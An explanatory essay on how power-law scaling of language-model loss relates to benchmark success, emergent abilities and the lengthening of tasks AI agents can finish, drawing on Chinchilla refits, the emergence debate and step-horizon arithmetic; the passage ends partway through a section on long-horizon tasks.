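# How Power-Law Scaling of Loss Can Yield Accelerating Gains in AI Capability and Time Saved

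## Scaling laws for loss and the argument over diminishing returns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split a vast amount of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all start from this training. Researchers have found that the predictions improve along regular curves, called scaling laws, as the computation used in training grows. They can forecast how much better the predictions will get, and that each further improvement will require far more computation than the last.

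Under the scaling laws, prediction improves slowly, and each further gain takes more compute. Yet the tasks that models can finish have lengthened exponentially over the years. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Some people in the industry expect economic value to grow faster still. Whether these trends contradict each other depends on what one measures and what one plots it against.

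### Loss, compute and the power law

If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, the surprise of that token is −ln p, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A token given a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats. Loss is the average surprise per token over text that the developers held back from training, so lower is better. A loss of 3 nats per token means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to 13.5%.

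Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For example, many continuations are reasonable after "her name was". The floor, written E, is the level that no model could get below, and the reducible loss is the part of the loss above it.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. The standard estimate is C ≈ 6·N·D for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. For example, if a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

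A power law is a relation y = a·x^b, in which each multiplication of x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes it makes a straight line of slope b. For loss, the usual form is

L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ)

where K is a constant and κ (kappa) says how fast the reducible part shrinks.

### Why one law gives a million and the other ninety

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted the loss L as a power law in compute C with no floor, and found L proportional to C^(−0.050) when compute is well divided between model size and data. Under this fit, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

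Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling-off of loss in their data but expected one, since natural language has some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a floor on loss. They roughly estimated that the trend would break near 1.7 nats per token, though the compute at which this would happen was uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They also suggested that, near that point, a model's distance from the floor would be the more meaningful measure of performance, and that a small reduction in that distance might bring a large qualitative gain.

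Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. To get a law in compute alone, hold C = 6·N·D fixed and pick the N and D that minimise the loss. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, and the result is the formula above with κ = αβ/(α+β), a derivation that Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes out. With these exponents κ is about 0.15, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. The work goes by the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test it.

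The figure of a million applies to the whole loss, while the figure of ninety applies only to the part above the floor. A later and better fit of the same formula (described below) gives Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a total loss of about 1.97 nats. This consists of a floor of 1.82, a model-size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.08, so only 8% of the loss is reducible. Under this fit, halving that 8% takes about 49 times the compute and lowers the total by only 4%. No amount of compute can halve the total, because that would mean going below the floor.

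The two exponents also conflict less than they appear to. On a law with a floor, the local slope of total loss equals κ times the reducible share of the loss. If κ is 0.18 and 28% of the loss is reducible, the slope is 0.05, which matches the OpenAI figure. On the later fit, this happens at around 10^20 FLOP. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text and different tokens, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also finds that the two laws have similar slopes from about 10^18 or 10^19 up to 10^22 FLOP, and that they diverge outside that range.

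The value of κ is less certain than the original paper suggested. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. The optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made the fit worse. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. Another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), gives a steeper exponent on data.

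Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Neural Scaling Universality* that κ should be exactly 1/6. They attribute the exponents to generic features of the architecture, such as the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, whereas the more common view is that they come from patterns in the data. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs verification, though it fits data from two model families, Chinchilla and Farseer.

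| Fit | α (model size) | β (data) | κ | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | about 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.18 | about 49× |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.20 | about 33× |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.17 | 64× |

Three of these four rows are based only on the Chinchilla runs, and the fourth is partly based on them, yet the compute needed for a halving varies almost threefold across the rows.

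### From compute to the calendar

Developers do not hold compute constant. If it grows by a factor g each year, then C(t) = C₀·g^t, and the reducible loss R becomes

R(t) = R₀·g^(−κt)

The power law in compute therefore becomes exponential decay over time. The reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year and halves every ln 2/(κ·ln g) years. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year (g ≈ 12). With κ = 0.15, the reducible loss falls by about 31% a year and halves in a little under two years. With κ = 0.18, it halves in about 19 months.

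Everything here depends on compute growing exponentially. Lu considers the case where efficiency stops improving and the yearly budget stays flat, so cumulative compute grows only linearly. With κ = 0.18, the first halving of reducible loss would then take 48 years.

Loss falls by a steady percentage each year, but the improvement in nats gets smaller, so the loss curve itself does not accelerate. If gains do accelerate, the acceleration must come from how lower loss translates into better performance on the things people want models to do.

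### Ord's paradox and Altman's three observations

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the pessimistic reading in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 fit, compute must then grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the resources it requires grow as a power of the target, but the powers they have in mind rarely exceed 3.

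Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in most areas of life a 70-fold increase in resources should produce a visible improvement. He argues that better algorithms don't solve the problem, since they only lower the constant in front of the same curve, and he considers the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the weak point is his use of 1/loss to measure accuracy, because loss is in nats, which are already logarithmic units. In his own example, a million-fold increase in compute cuts loss from 6 to 3 nats. That doubles accuracy by his measure, but it raises the typical probability of the right token twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, and neither measure is obviously the true one. The return also looks better under scaling laws that include a floor on loss, where a 70-fold increase in compute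 cuts the reducible loss roughly in half.

Ord also takes the bend in the Chinchilla curve as a sign that scaling is even worse than a power law. For total loss this is correct. But a power law with a floor under it bends in just this way, so the bend is no evidence that the reducible part has stopped following the law. (The Chinchilla team reported the curvature itself, and left it for future work.)

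Ord grants that progress over time has been impressive, and that financial returns may scale very well with compute even though the technical measures scale poorly. He notes that if those returns grow faster than compute, that would explain why the market has a few companies, each investing all it can.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asserts something close to that in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*. The first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The third is that the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

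Ord and Altman hardly disagree about Altman's first observation, since the logarithmic returns it describes are what Ord complains about. The observation is exact if intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of reducible loss, because the scaling law then makes intelligence a straight line against log C, with slope κ. If intelligence is instead defined as the fall in loss measured in nats, it flattens out even against log C. Altman does not say which definition he means or offer any other unit, so whether the observation holds depends partly on how intelligence is measured.

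The argument depends entirely on the third claim, which the essay asserts without a derivation, data or a definition of value. If intelligence I equals ln C, where C is compute, then value that grew only exponentially in I, as e^(b·I), would equal C^b, an ordinary power law in compute. For b below 1, doubling the compute would less than double the value, and investors would still face diminishing returns. Super-exponential value is a much stronger claim. For example, e^(I²) outgrows every fixed power of C, so each doubling of compute would eventually more than double the value. Growth of that kind would justify exponential spending.

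### Three horizontal axes

Much of this disagreement arises because people don't state the horizontal axis. Whether the same quantity accelerates can depend on whether it is plotted against compute, the logarithm of compute, or calendar time.

| Quantity | Against compute | Against log compute | Against calendar time, if compute grows by a fixed factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| log C | slows | steady | steady |
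| 1/(reducible loss), which goes as C^0.18 | slows | accelerates | accelerates |
| A value that goes as C^1.2 | accelerates | accelerates | accelerates |

In the middle row, the reciprocal of reducible loss doubles about every 19 months at current rates, but each doubling requires 49 times the effective compute of the one before. It therefore shows steeply diminishing returns when plotted against effective compute, even though it grows exponentially when plotted against time. Ord's complaint concerns the first axis, Altman's third observation the second, and the lengthening of tasks from year to year the third, so all of them could be true together. How much compute each doubling of task length requires is a separate empirical question.

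The last two columns agree only while compute keeps growing by the same factor. If that growth slows, progress will flatten over time even if the curve against log compute stays the same. Effective compute grows twelvefold in the time that physical compute grows fourfold, so a plot of successive models against physical compute will show an exponent about 1.8 times too large, because gains from better algorithms are attributed to hardware. Ord's remark that algorithms only change the constant also has less force when that constant falls by a factor of three every year, which adds a great deal to progress over time.

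### Whether the law still describes training

Recent work supports the general shape of the law but gives more reason for caution about extrapolating it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares power laws with exponentials as descriptions of how loss falls with data, and the power laws have 50 to 100 times less squared error. The same shape appears when networks learn to predict random walks, so it does not seem to depend on anything specific to language. But a good fit to existing data is only weak support for a forecast beyond its range. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explains over 99% of the variation in the full set of Farseer runs. When it is fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection of those runs, its error on distant extrapolations is about six times that of a rival formula in which model size and data interact.

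Training practice has also moved away from the conditions the law assumes. Developers now train many models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, because a small model is cheaper to run. These models therefore don't reach the lowest loss possible for their training compute. The classical law also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats this as one regime among several and adds a correction for the value of repeated tokens. Outsiders can't check the largest runs, since companies often keep their training curves confidential, so the claim that the loss law holds at the frontier is only a reasonable extrapolation from smaller public model families.

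The bigger change is reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward when a checker accepts the answer. The natural measure here is the pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question and found that an S-shaped curve in log compute fits better than a plain power law:

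pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it predicted the next 50,000 closely. The ceiling depends on the training setup; computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The curve differs less from the older law than it seems to, because well past C_mid the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), much as reducible loss shrinks under the older law.

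Forecasts for RL, however, reach much less far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-curve and a straight line in log compute both fit almost perfectly. In mathematics, extrapolation was highly reliable only up to twice the compute used for the fit, and there was more scatter in coding and planning. By comparison, the 2020 work covered seven orders of magnitude.

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, is more pessimistic about how much compute further gains require. From OpenAI's charts, he estimates that raising a model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times the RL compute, or else 100 times the compute used to answer. He also says that the scaling of pre-training (the text-prediction stage) had already stalled, though he gives no loss figures for it. His estimates, from October 2025, rest on a handful of charts, some of which have no numbers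 on the compute axis.

A percentage score is an awkward basis for such a verdict anyway, because it must flatten near 100% whatever the model is learning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a measure with no ceiling, the number of reasoning steps a model can learn to chain through RL. The training compute needed grows as a power of that depth, with exponents from 1.05 to 2.60 depending on how rich the logic is. Over the range tested, doubling the depth takes between two and six times the compute, a much smaller increase than the loss curves imply for a proportional improvement in loss.

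## How a steady fall in loss becomes a sudden rise in success on one task

Loss measures a model's predictions one token at a time, but most tasks require many tokens to be right. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. Small improvements on each token therefore multiply across the task, so a model can go from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time while its loss keeps falling at the usual slow pace.

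### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose a task has T decisive tokens, the ones a model must get right for its answer to count, and let L be the model's loss on those tokens. Surprise is −ln p, so a token with surprise L comes out right with probability e^(−L). If that holds for each of the T tokens, the model gets all of them right with probability

S = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

A digit in a sum has only one correct value, so there is no floor here and L can fall towards zero. If L falls with compute in the way reducible loss does, as K·C^(−κ), then

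S = exp(−K·T·C^(−κ))

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula, with A and α in place of K and κ, and uses it to explain why scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows.

For a task with 100 decisive tokens, repeated halvings of the loss work out as follows.

| Loss per decisive token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Gain in percentage points |
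|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.7% | |
| 0.025 | 97.5% | 8% | 8 |
| 0.0125 | 98.8% | 29% | 20 |
| 0.00625 | 99.4% | 54% | 25 |
| 0.003125 | 99.7% | 73% | 20 |

Each time the loss halves, the new success rate is the square root of the old one. The first halving raises the chance of getting each token right by less than three percentage points, but it makes a correct answer twelve times as likely. The newsletter Interconnects compares this to chip-making, where the material goes through hundreds or thousands of successive steps. If each of 1,000 steps works 99.9% of the time, 36.8% of the material survives. If each works 99.99% of the time, about 90% survives.

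The gains shrink again as the success rate nears 100%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that when LT is small, the failure rate is roughly LT, so halving the remaining failures takes another halving of the loss. Under the later Chinchilla fit, each halving of the loss takes 49 times the compute, so the four halvings in the table together take nearly six million times the compute.

### Where the acceleration ends

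Write m for LT, which is roughly the number of errors in an average attempt when L is small. The slope of success against log compute is then

dS/d(ln C) = κ·m·e^(−m)

As compute grows and m falls, the product m·e^(−m) rises until m reaches 1 and then shrinks, so the curve is steepest when S = e^(−1), or about 37%. Success on a single task therefore accelerates against log compute only until the model makes about one error per attempt. This shape is a Gompertz curve, whereas the more familiar logistic curve is symmetrical and steepest at 50%.

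If compute grows by a fixed factor each year, the same turning point applies to calendar time. Against raw compute, however, with κ = 0.18, success stops accelerating once it reaches about 0.14%, so almost the whole visible climb shows diminishing returns.

The formula also implies that a longer task does not have a steeper curve. T is only a multiplier inside the exponent, so changing it shifts the curve along the log-compute axis without altering its shape. The steepness depends only on κ. With κ = 0.18, success rises by at most 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 30 million times the compute. Even with effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that takes about seven years, so the rise is not very sudden. The formula explains why success seems to appear without warning, since a model far down the curve scores practically zero,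 but a jump within one tenfold increase in compute needs a further explanation.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Such jumps drew attention in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected eight cases from five model families, all using few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question.

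On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2×10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the sharp improvement at 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5×10^23 FLOP did far better.

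Another of their cases shows that people can misread a flat curve. Given one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google later used a design broadly similar to GPT-3's for PaLM, trained it with 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, and found that PaLM beat chance.

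Wei and colleagues had already noted that scoring by exact match could make a series of small improvements look like one jump. On six of the tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer was falling even in small models whose scores had not moved. But they could not predict from this where the scores would start to rise, and they pointed out that jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string.

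Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection into a full alternative explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their mathematical model is the e^(−LT) argument, with the number of parameters in place of compute. If the loss per token falls smoothly, performance will appear to jump under an all-or-nothing score but not under one that gives partial credit.

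They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer) instead of exact match, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so they also generated many more questions, and found that even the small models did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

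They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under either exact match or a rule that gave a point if the correct option had the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA's jumps with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps deliberately in small networks that classified handwritten characters. These networks improved gradually, but appeared to improve suddenly when the team counted only sequences in which every character was right.

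Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that some apparent jumps on BIG-Bench may be due to chance, because it offers so many combinations of task, score and model family. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though the figures they give multiply to about 88,000. They claimed that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, but did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

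The arithmetic experiment is convincing because the answers stayed fixed while the scoring changed, but it does not show that the ordinary scaling law for loss is enough to produce the jumps. For success to rise from 5% to 80% over a tenfold increase in compute, κ would have to be about 1.1, roughly six times its value for average text. So if a jump that sharp is real, loss on the decisive tokens must have fallen much faster than loss on average text.

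### When only the right answer counts

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, where 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. Jason Wei argues against partial credit in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He says that a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it credit is unhelpful and the amount would be arbitrary.

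The disagreement is partly about what a score is for. Partial credit can show a forecaster that a model is getting closer to succeeding at a task it still always fails, but a wrong total of 376 is still no use to the person who needed the right one. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete trains, the height of the jump grows smoothly, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

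How much all-or-nothing scoring distorts a model's value depends on the task. A payment to a nearly correct account number is a failure, while a translation with two clumsy sentences may need only a minute's editing. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have all-or-nothing thresholds. Where partial work is useless, the acceleration is real for the user, even if it comes from a smooth decline in errors.

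The other half of the dispute is whether a smooth measure can predict when exact-match scores will rise. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it can. Windows on Theory suggests this is difficult because people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Developers might therefore forecast a larger model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

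Changing the score does not always remove the jump. Wei shows that for one task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink. On another, several scores that award partial credit rise sharply at the same scale. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, also told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous measures.

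### Tasks that stay at chance until loss is low enough

The most systematic evidence for this objection comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against pre-training loss to compare small models trained for a long time directly with large models trained briefly. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They tested three of the models repeatedly during training. These had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each.

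Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight question sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school-level math word problems (GSM8K) in English and Chinese.

Scoring rules alone can't easily explain the split. RACE, a reading-comprehension test, has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, yet scores on it rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage containing the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it. The e^(−LT) formula doesn't explain much about MMLU either, because each answer is a single letter and small errors can't accumulate over a long string of tokens. Everything needed for a correct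 answer must come together inside the network before it produces the letter.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score (lower is better) did improve before the threshold, but no model did better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5, so it can halve its score by spreading the probability evenly, without getting any better at identifying the correct answer. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, where a smooth Brier curve was used to argue that the jump was an illusion.

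The 2.2 threshold is specific to the tokeniser and mix of training text that Du and colleagues used, because loss depends on both. It can't be compared with the Chinchilla floor or with the loss of another company's model. Du and colleagues also warn that new thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales. Their finding is compatible with a steep but continuous rise in success, because a success rate just above chance looks the same as chance on a finite test.

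Later research has not settled the matter. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. It reports that some of the remaining jumps appear when researchers train the same model from several random starting points. The runs fall into two groups, and only the average across many runs is gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This answers the scoring objection better than another exact-match curve would, though small models are weak evidence about large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested in October 2026.

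### How well loss and compute predict benchmark scores

For anyone planning a training run, the useful question is whether the smaller models' results would have forecast the larger model's score. The usual method fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success are a straight line in log compute:

ln(S/(1 − S)) = a + b·ln C

Fogelson and colleagues report that Owen (2024) fitted curves of this kind to BIG-Bench and MMLU. He pooled public models from different families, which adds error because some families perform much better than others with the same compute.

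Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way around this. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for the few dimensions that best explained the differences between models. One dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within a family, the main dimension rose almost linearly with log compute. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

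They then used these dimensions, instead of raw compute, to predict scores on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4×10^22 FLOP and tested them on 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. The scores followed smooth S-curves, and Ruan and colleagues could often use models that were only slightly better than chance to predict where the scores would rise. These forecasts were much better than those based on raw compute.

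The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024, and their predictions held up when the team checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Predicting the results of new models is a much stronger test than fitting old data well, and it meets part of Wei's challenge. Ruan and colleagues argue that some earlier jumps looked discontinuous because researchers had only about five models spread across many orders of magnitude, too few to show a steep curve's shape.

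However, their method predicts one set of scores from another, so it doesn't connect loss to success directly. It also needs some weak models that already do slightly better than chance. They reported accurate forecasts for AI agents too, but the only strong models they held out to test these forecasts were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. The newest models in the study date from before September 2024, so it didn't test whether the curves still hold after heavy reinforcement learning.

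Prediction is much harder for individual questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed the calculation from loss to score on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using five model families. They started with the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer among all possible continuations. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation between this probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it further.

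Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If the other three have 20% each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has 60%, it gets it wrong. As models improve, they tend to give more probability both to the correct option and to plausible wrong ones. For the same probability on the correct option, the probabilities on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude, and these fluctuations don't cancel out when averaged over questions. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. This is a problem for the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous measures for forecasting, since the Brier score was its main example for multiple choice.

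Forecasts do better when they combine many tests. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and others (2024), who found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks. Fogelson and colleagues describe a capability index that Ho and others (2025) built from many benchmarks, assuming that each follows an S-curve. The index correlates strongly with log compute. Together with the results of Ruan and colleagues, these findings give good support for a regular link between compute and general capability, but much less support for predicting the compute at which a model will first do a particular job.

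The choice of S-curve also matters for such forecasts. Far below the turning point, as compute decreases, a logistic curve falls as a power of compute, while the Gompertz curve from the e^(−LT) formula falls much faster. The two curves can nearly match in the middle and still give different success rates for very weak models, which are the only ones available when a task is new.

### Where the derivation breaks

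The formula gives the probability of producing one particular string of tokens, but many tasks have a huge number of acceptable answers. Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97 nats per token on ordinary text, so its chance of reproducing a given ten-token passage is typically around three in a billion, yet it can write many sensible ten-token sentences. Putting a model's published loss into e^(−LT) therefore gives a meaningless estimate of its success on a task. L has to be the loss on the tokens that decide whether the answer is right, and nobody knows how to identify those tokens in an essay or a software design.

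Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit that their assumption of independent tokens is false, but defend it as an approximation that gives the right general shape. The formula doesn't need the assumption for a single question with one acceptable string. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so −ln S is exactly the sum of their surprises. Averaging the loss over many questions introduces the error. Suppose each question has 100 decisive tokens, and the loss per token is zero on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The average loss is 0.05, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.7%. The true rate is 50%, because the model always gets the easy half right.

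When mistakes cluster in hard questions, success is therefore higher at a given average loss, and its later rise is slower. A reader commenting on Interconnects distinguished several reasons why a model might fail at 1% of steps. It might have bad luck in choosing among likely tokens, meet a few steps that are too hard for it, or lack one skill and fail whenever a task requires it. Only bad luck produces independent errors like those in the formula. Several attempts, with a way to pick the best one, could remove many of those errors but would do little about a missing skill.

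The formula e^(−LT) assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. If the software always takes the most likely token instead, a model that gives every correct digit a 95% probability will get a 100-digit sum right every time, whereas the formula predicts a 0.6% success rate. Success then depends on whether the correct token ranks first, so it can change abruptly when the correct token moves into first place.

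The largest gap is between average loss and loss on the tokens that decide whether a model succeeds at a task. Du and colleagues point out that pre-training loss averages over every token in every document, and that documents differ greatly. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is a digit in an arithmetic answer. A model that guesses these digits at random has a loss of 2.3 nats on them. If it suddenly learned arithmetic perfectly, its average loss would fall by only 0.00023 nats, too little to see on any scaling curve. A smooth overall law is therefore compatible with an abrupt gain in one skill, because the law averages over many skills that models may acquire at different points. The spread of those points determines how quickly the number of tasks that models can do grows.

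## How fewer errors per step lengthen the tasks a model can finish

The formula S = e^(−LT) gives the chance of success on a task of length T. Solving for T instead gives the longest task a model can finish with a chosen chance of success, such as 50%. Unlike the success rate, which must flatten as it nears 100%, this length has no upper limit, so it can keep growing as long as errors keep getting rarer.

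### The step-horizon formula

It is easier to count a long task in steps than in tokens. A step might be one calculation, one edit to a file or one click on a web page. The per-step failure rate, ε, is the chance that the model makes a fatal error at one step, and the step accuracy is p = 1 − ε. Suppose that every step has the same ε, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model never repairs one. The chance of getting through H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to the success rate s that the user needs gives

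p^H = s

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

The step horizon H is the number of steps a model can take in a row before its chance of an error-free run falls below s. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε. Since ln(0.5) is about −0.69, the 50% step horizon is about 0.69/ε.

| Failure rate per step | Step accuracy | 50% step horizon | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 34 steps | |
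| 1% | 99% | 69 steps | 1 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 steps | 0.5 |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 steps | 0.25 |
| 0.125% | 99.875% | 554 steps | 0.125 |

The horizon doubles from each row to the next, while the gain in accuracy halves. If a model's horizon doubled every year, someone who tested it only on single steps would see accuracy gains of one percentage point, then half a point, then a quarter, and might conclude that progress had almost stopped. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a point adds about two steps to the horizon when starting from 98% and about 35 steps when starting from 99.5%.

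Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. The constant falls from 0.69 for a 50% success rate to 0.22 for 80% and 0.01 for 99%. A model that fails at 1% of steps can therefore complete a task of 69 steps with a 50% chance of success, 22 steps with an 80% chance, and only one step with a 99% chance.

The acceleration in the table comes from measuring task length against accuracy, which can't go above 100%. Anything that grows without limit has to accelerate when measured against a quantity with a ceiling. Length does not accelerate when measured against the failure rate, because each halving of ε doubles H. If ε falls with compute as reducible loss does, each doubling of length takes 49 times as much compute, the same as each halving of reducible loss, so the formula by itself doesn't remove diminishing returns to compute.

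On that assumption, the horizon would double about every 19 months at the current growth of effective compute. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Either errors on the steps that matter have been falling much faster than loss on average text, or something outside the formula has also been lengthening the tasks models can finish.

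### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

In the LessWrong post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shashwat Goel argued against the view that scaling must stop being worthwhile because each extra point of accuracy takes exponentially more data and compute. He said the evidence for that view comes from tests a model can answer in roughly one step, whereas most of the economic benefit comes from long tasks. He assumed that steps succeed independently and that all of them must succeed, and he concluded that the improvement in success over k steps grows exponentially with k.

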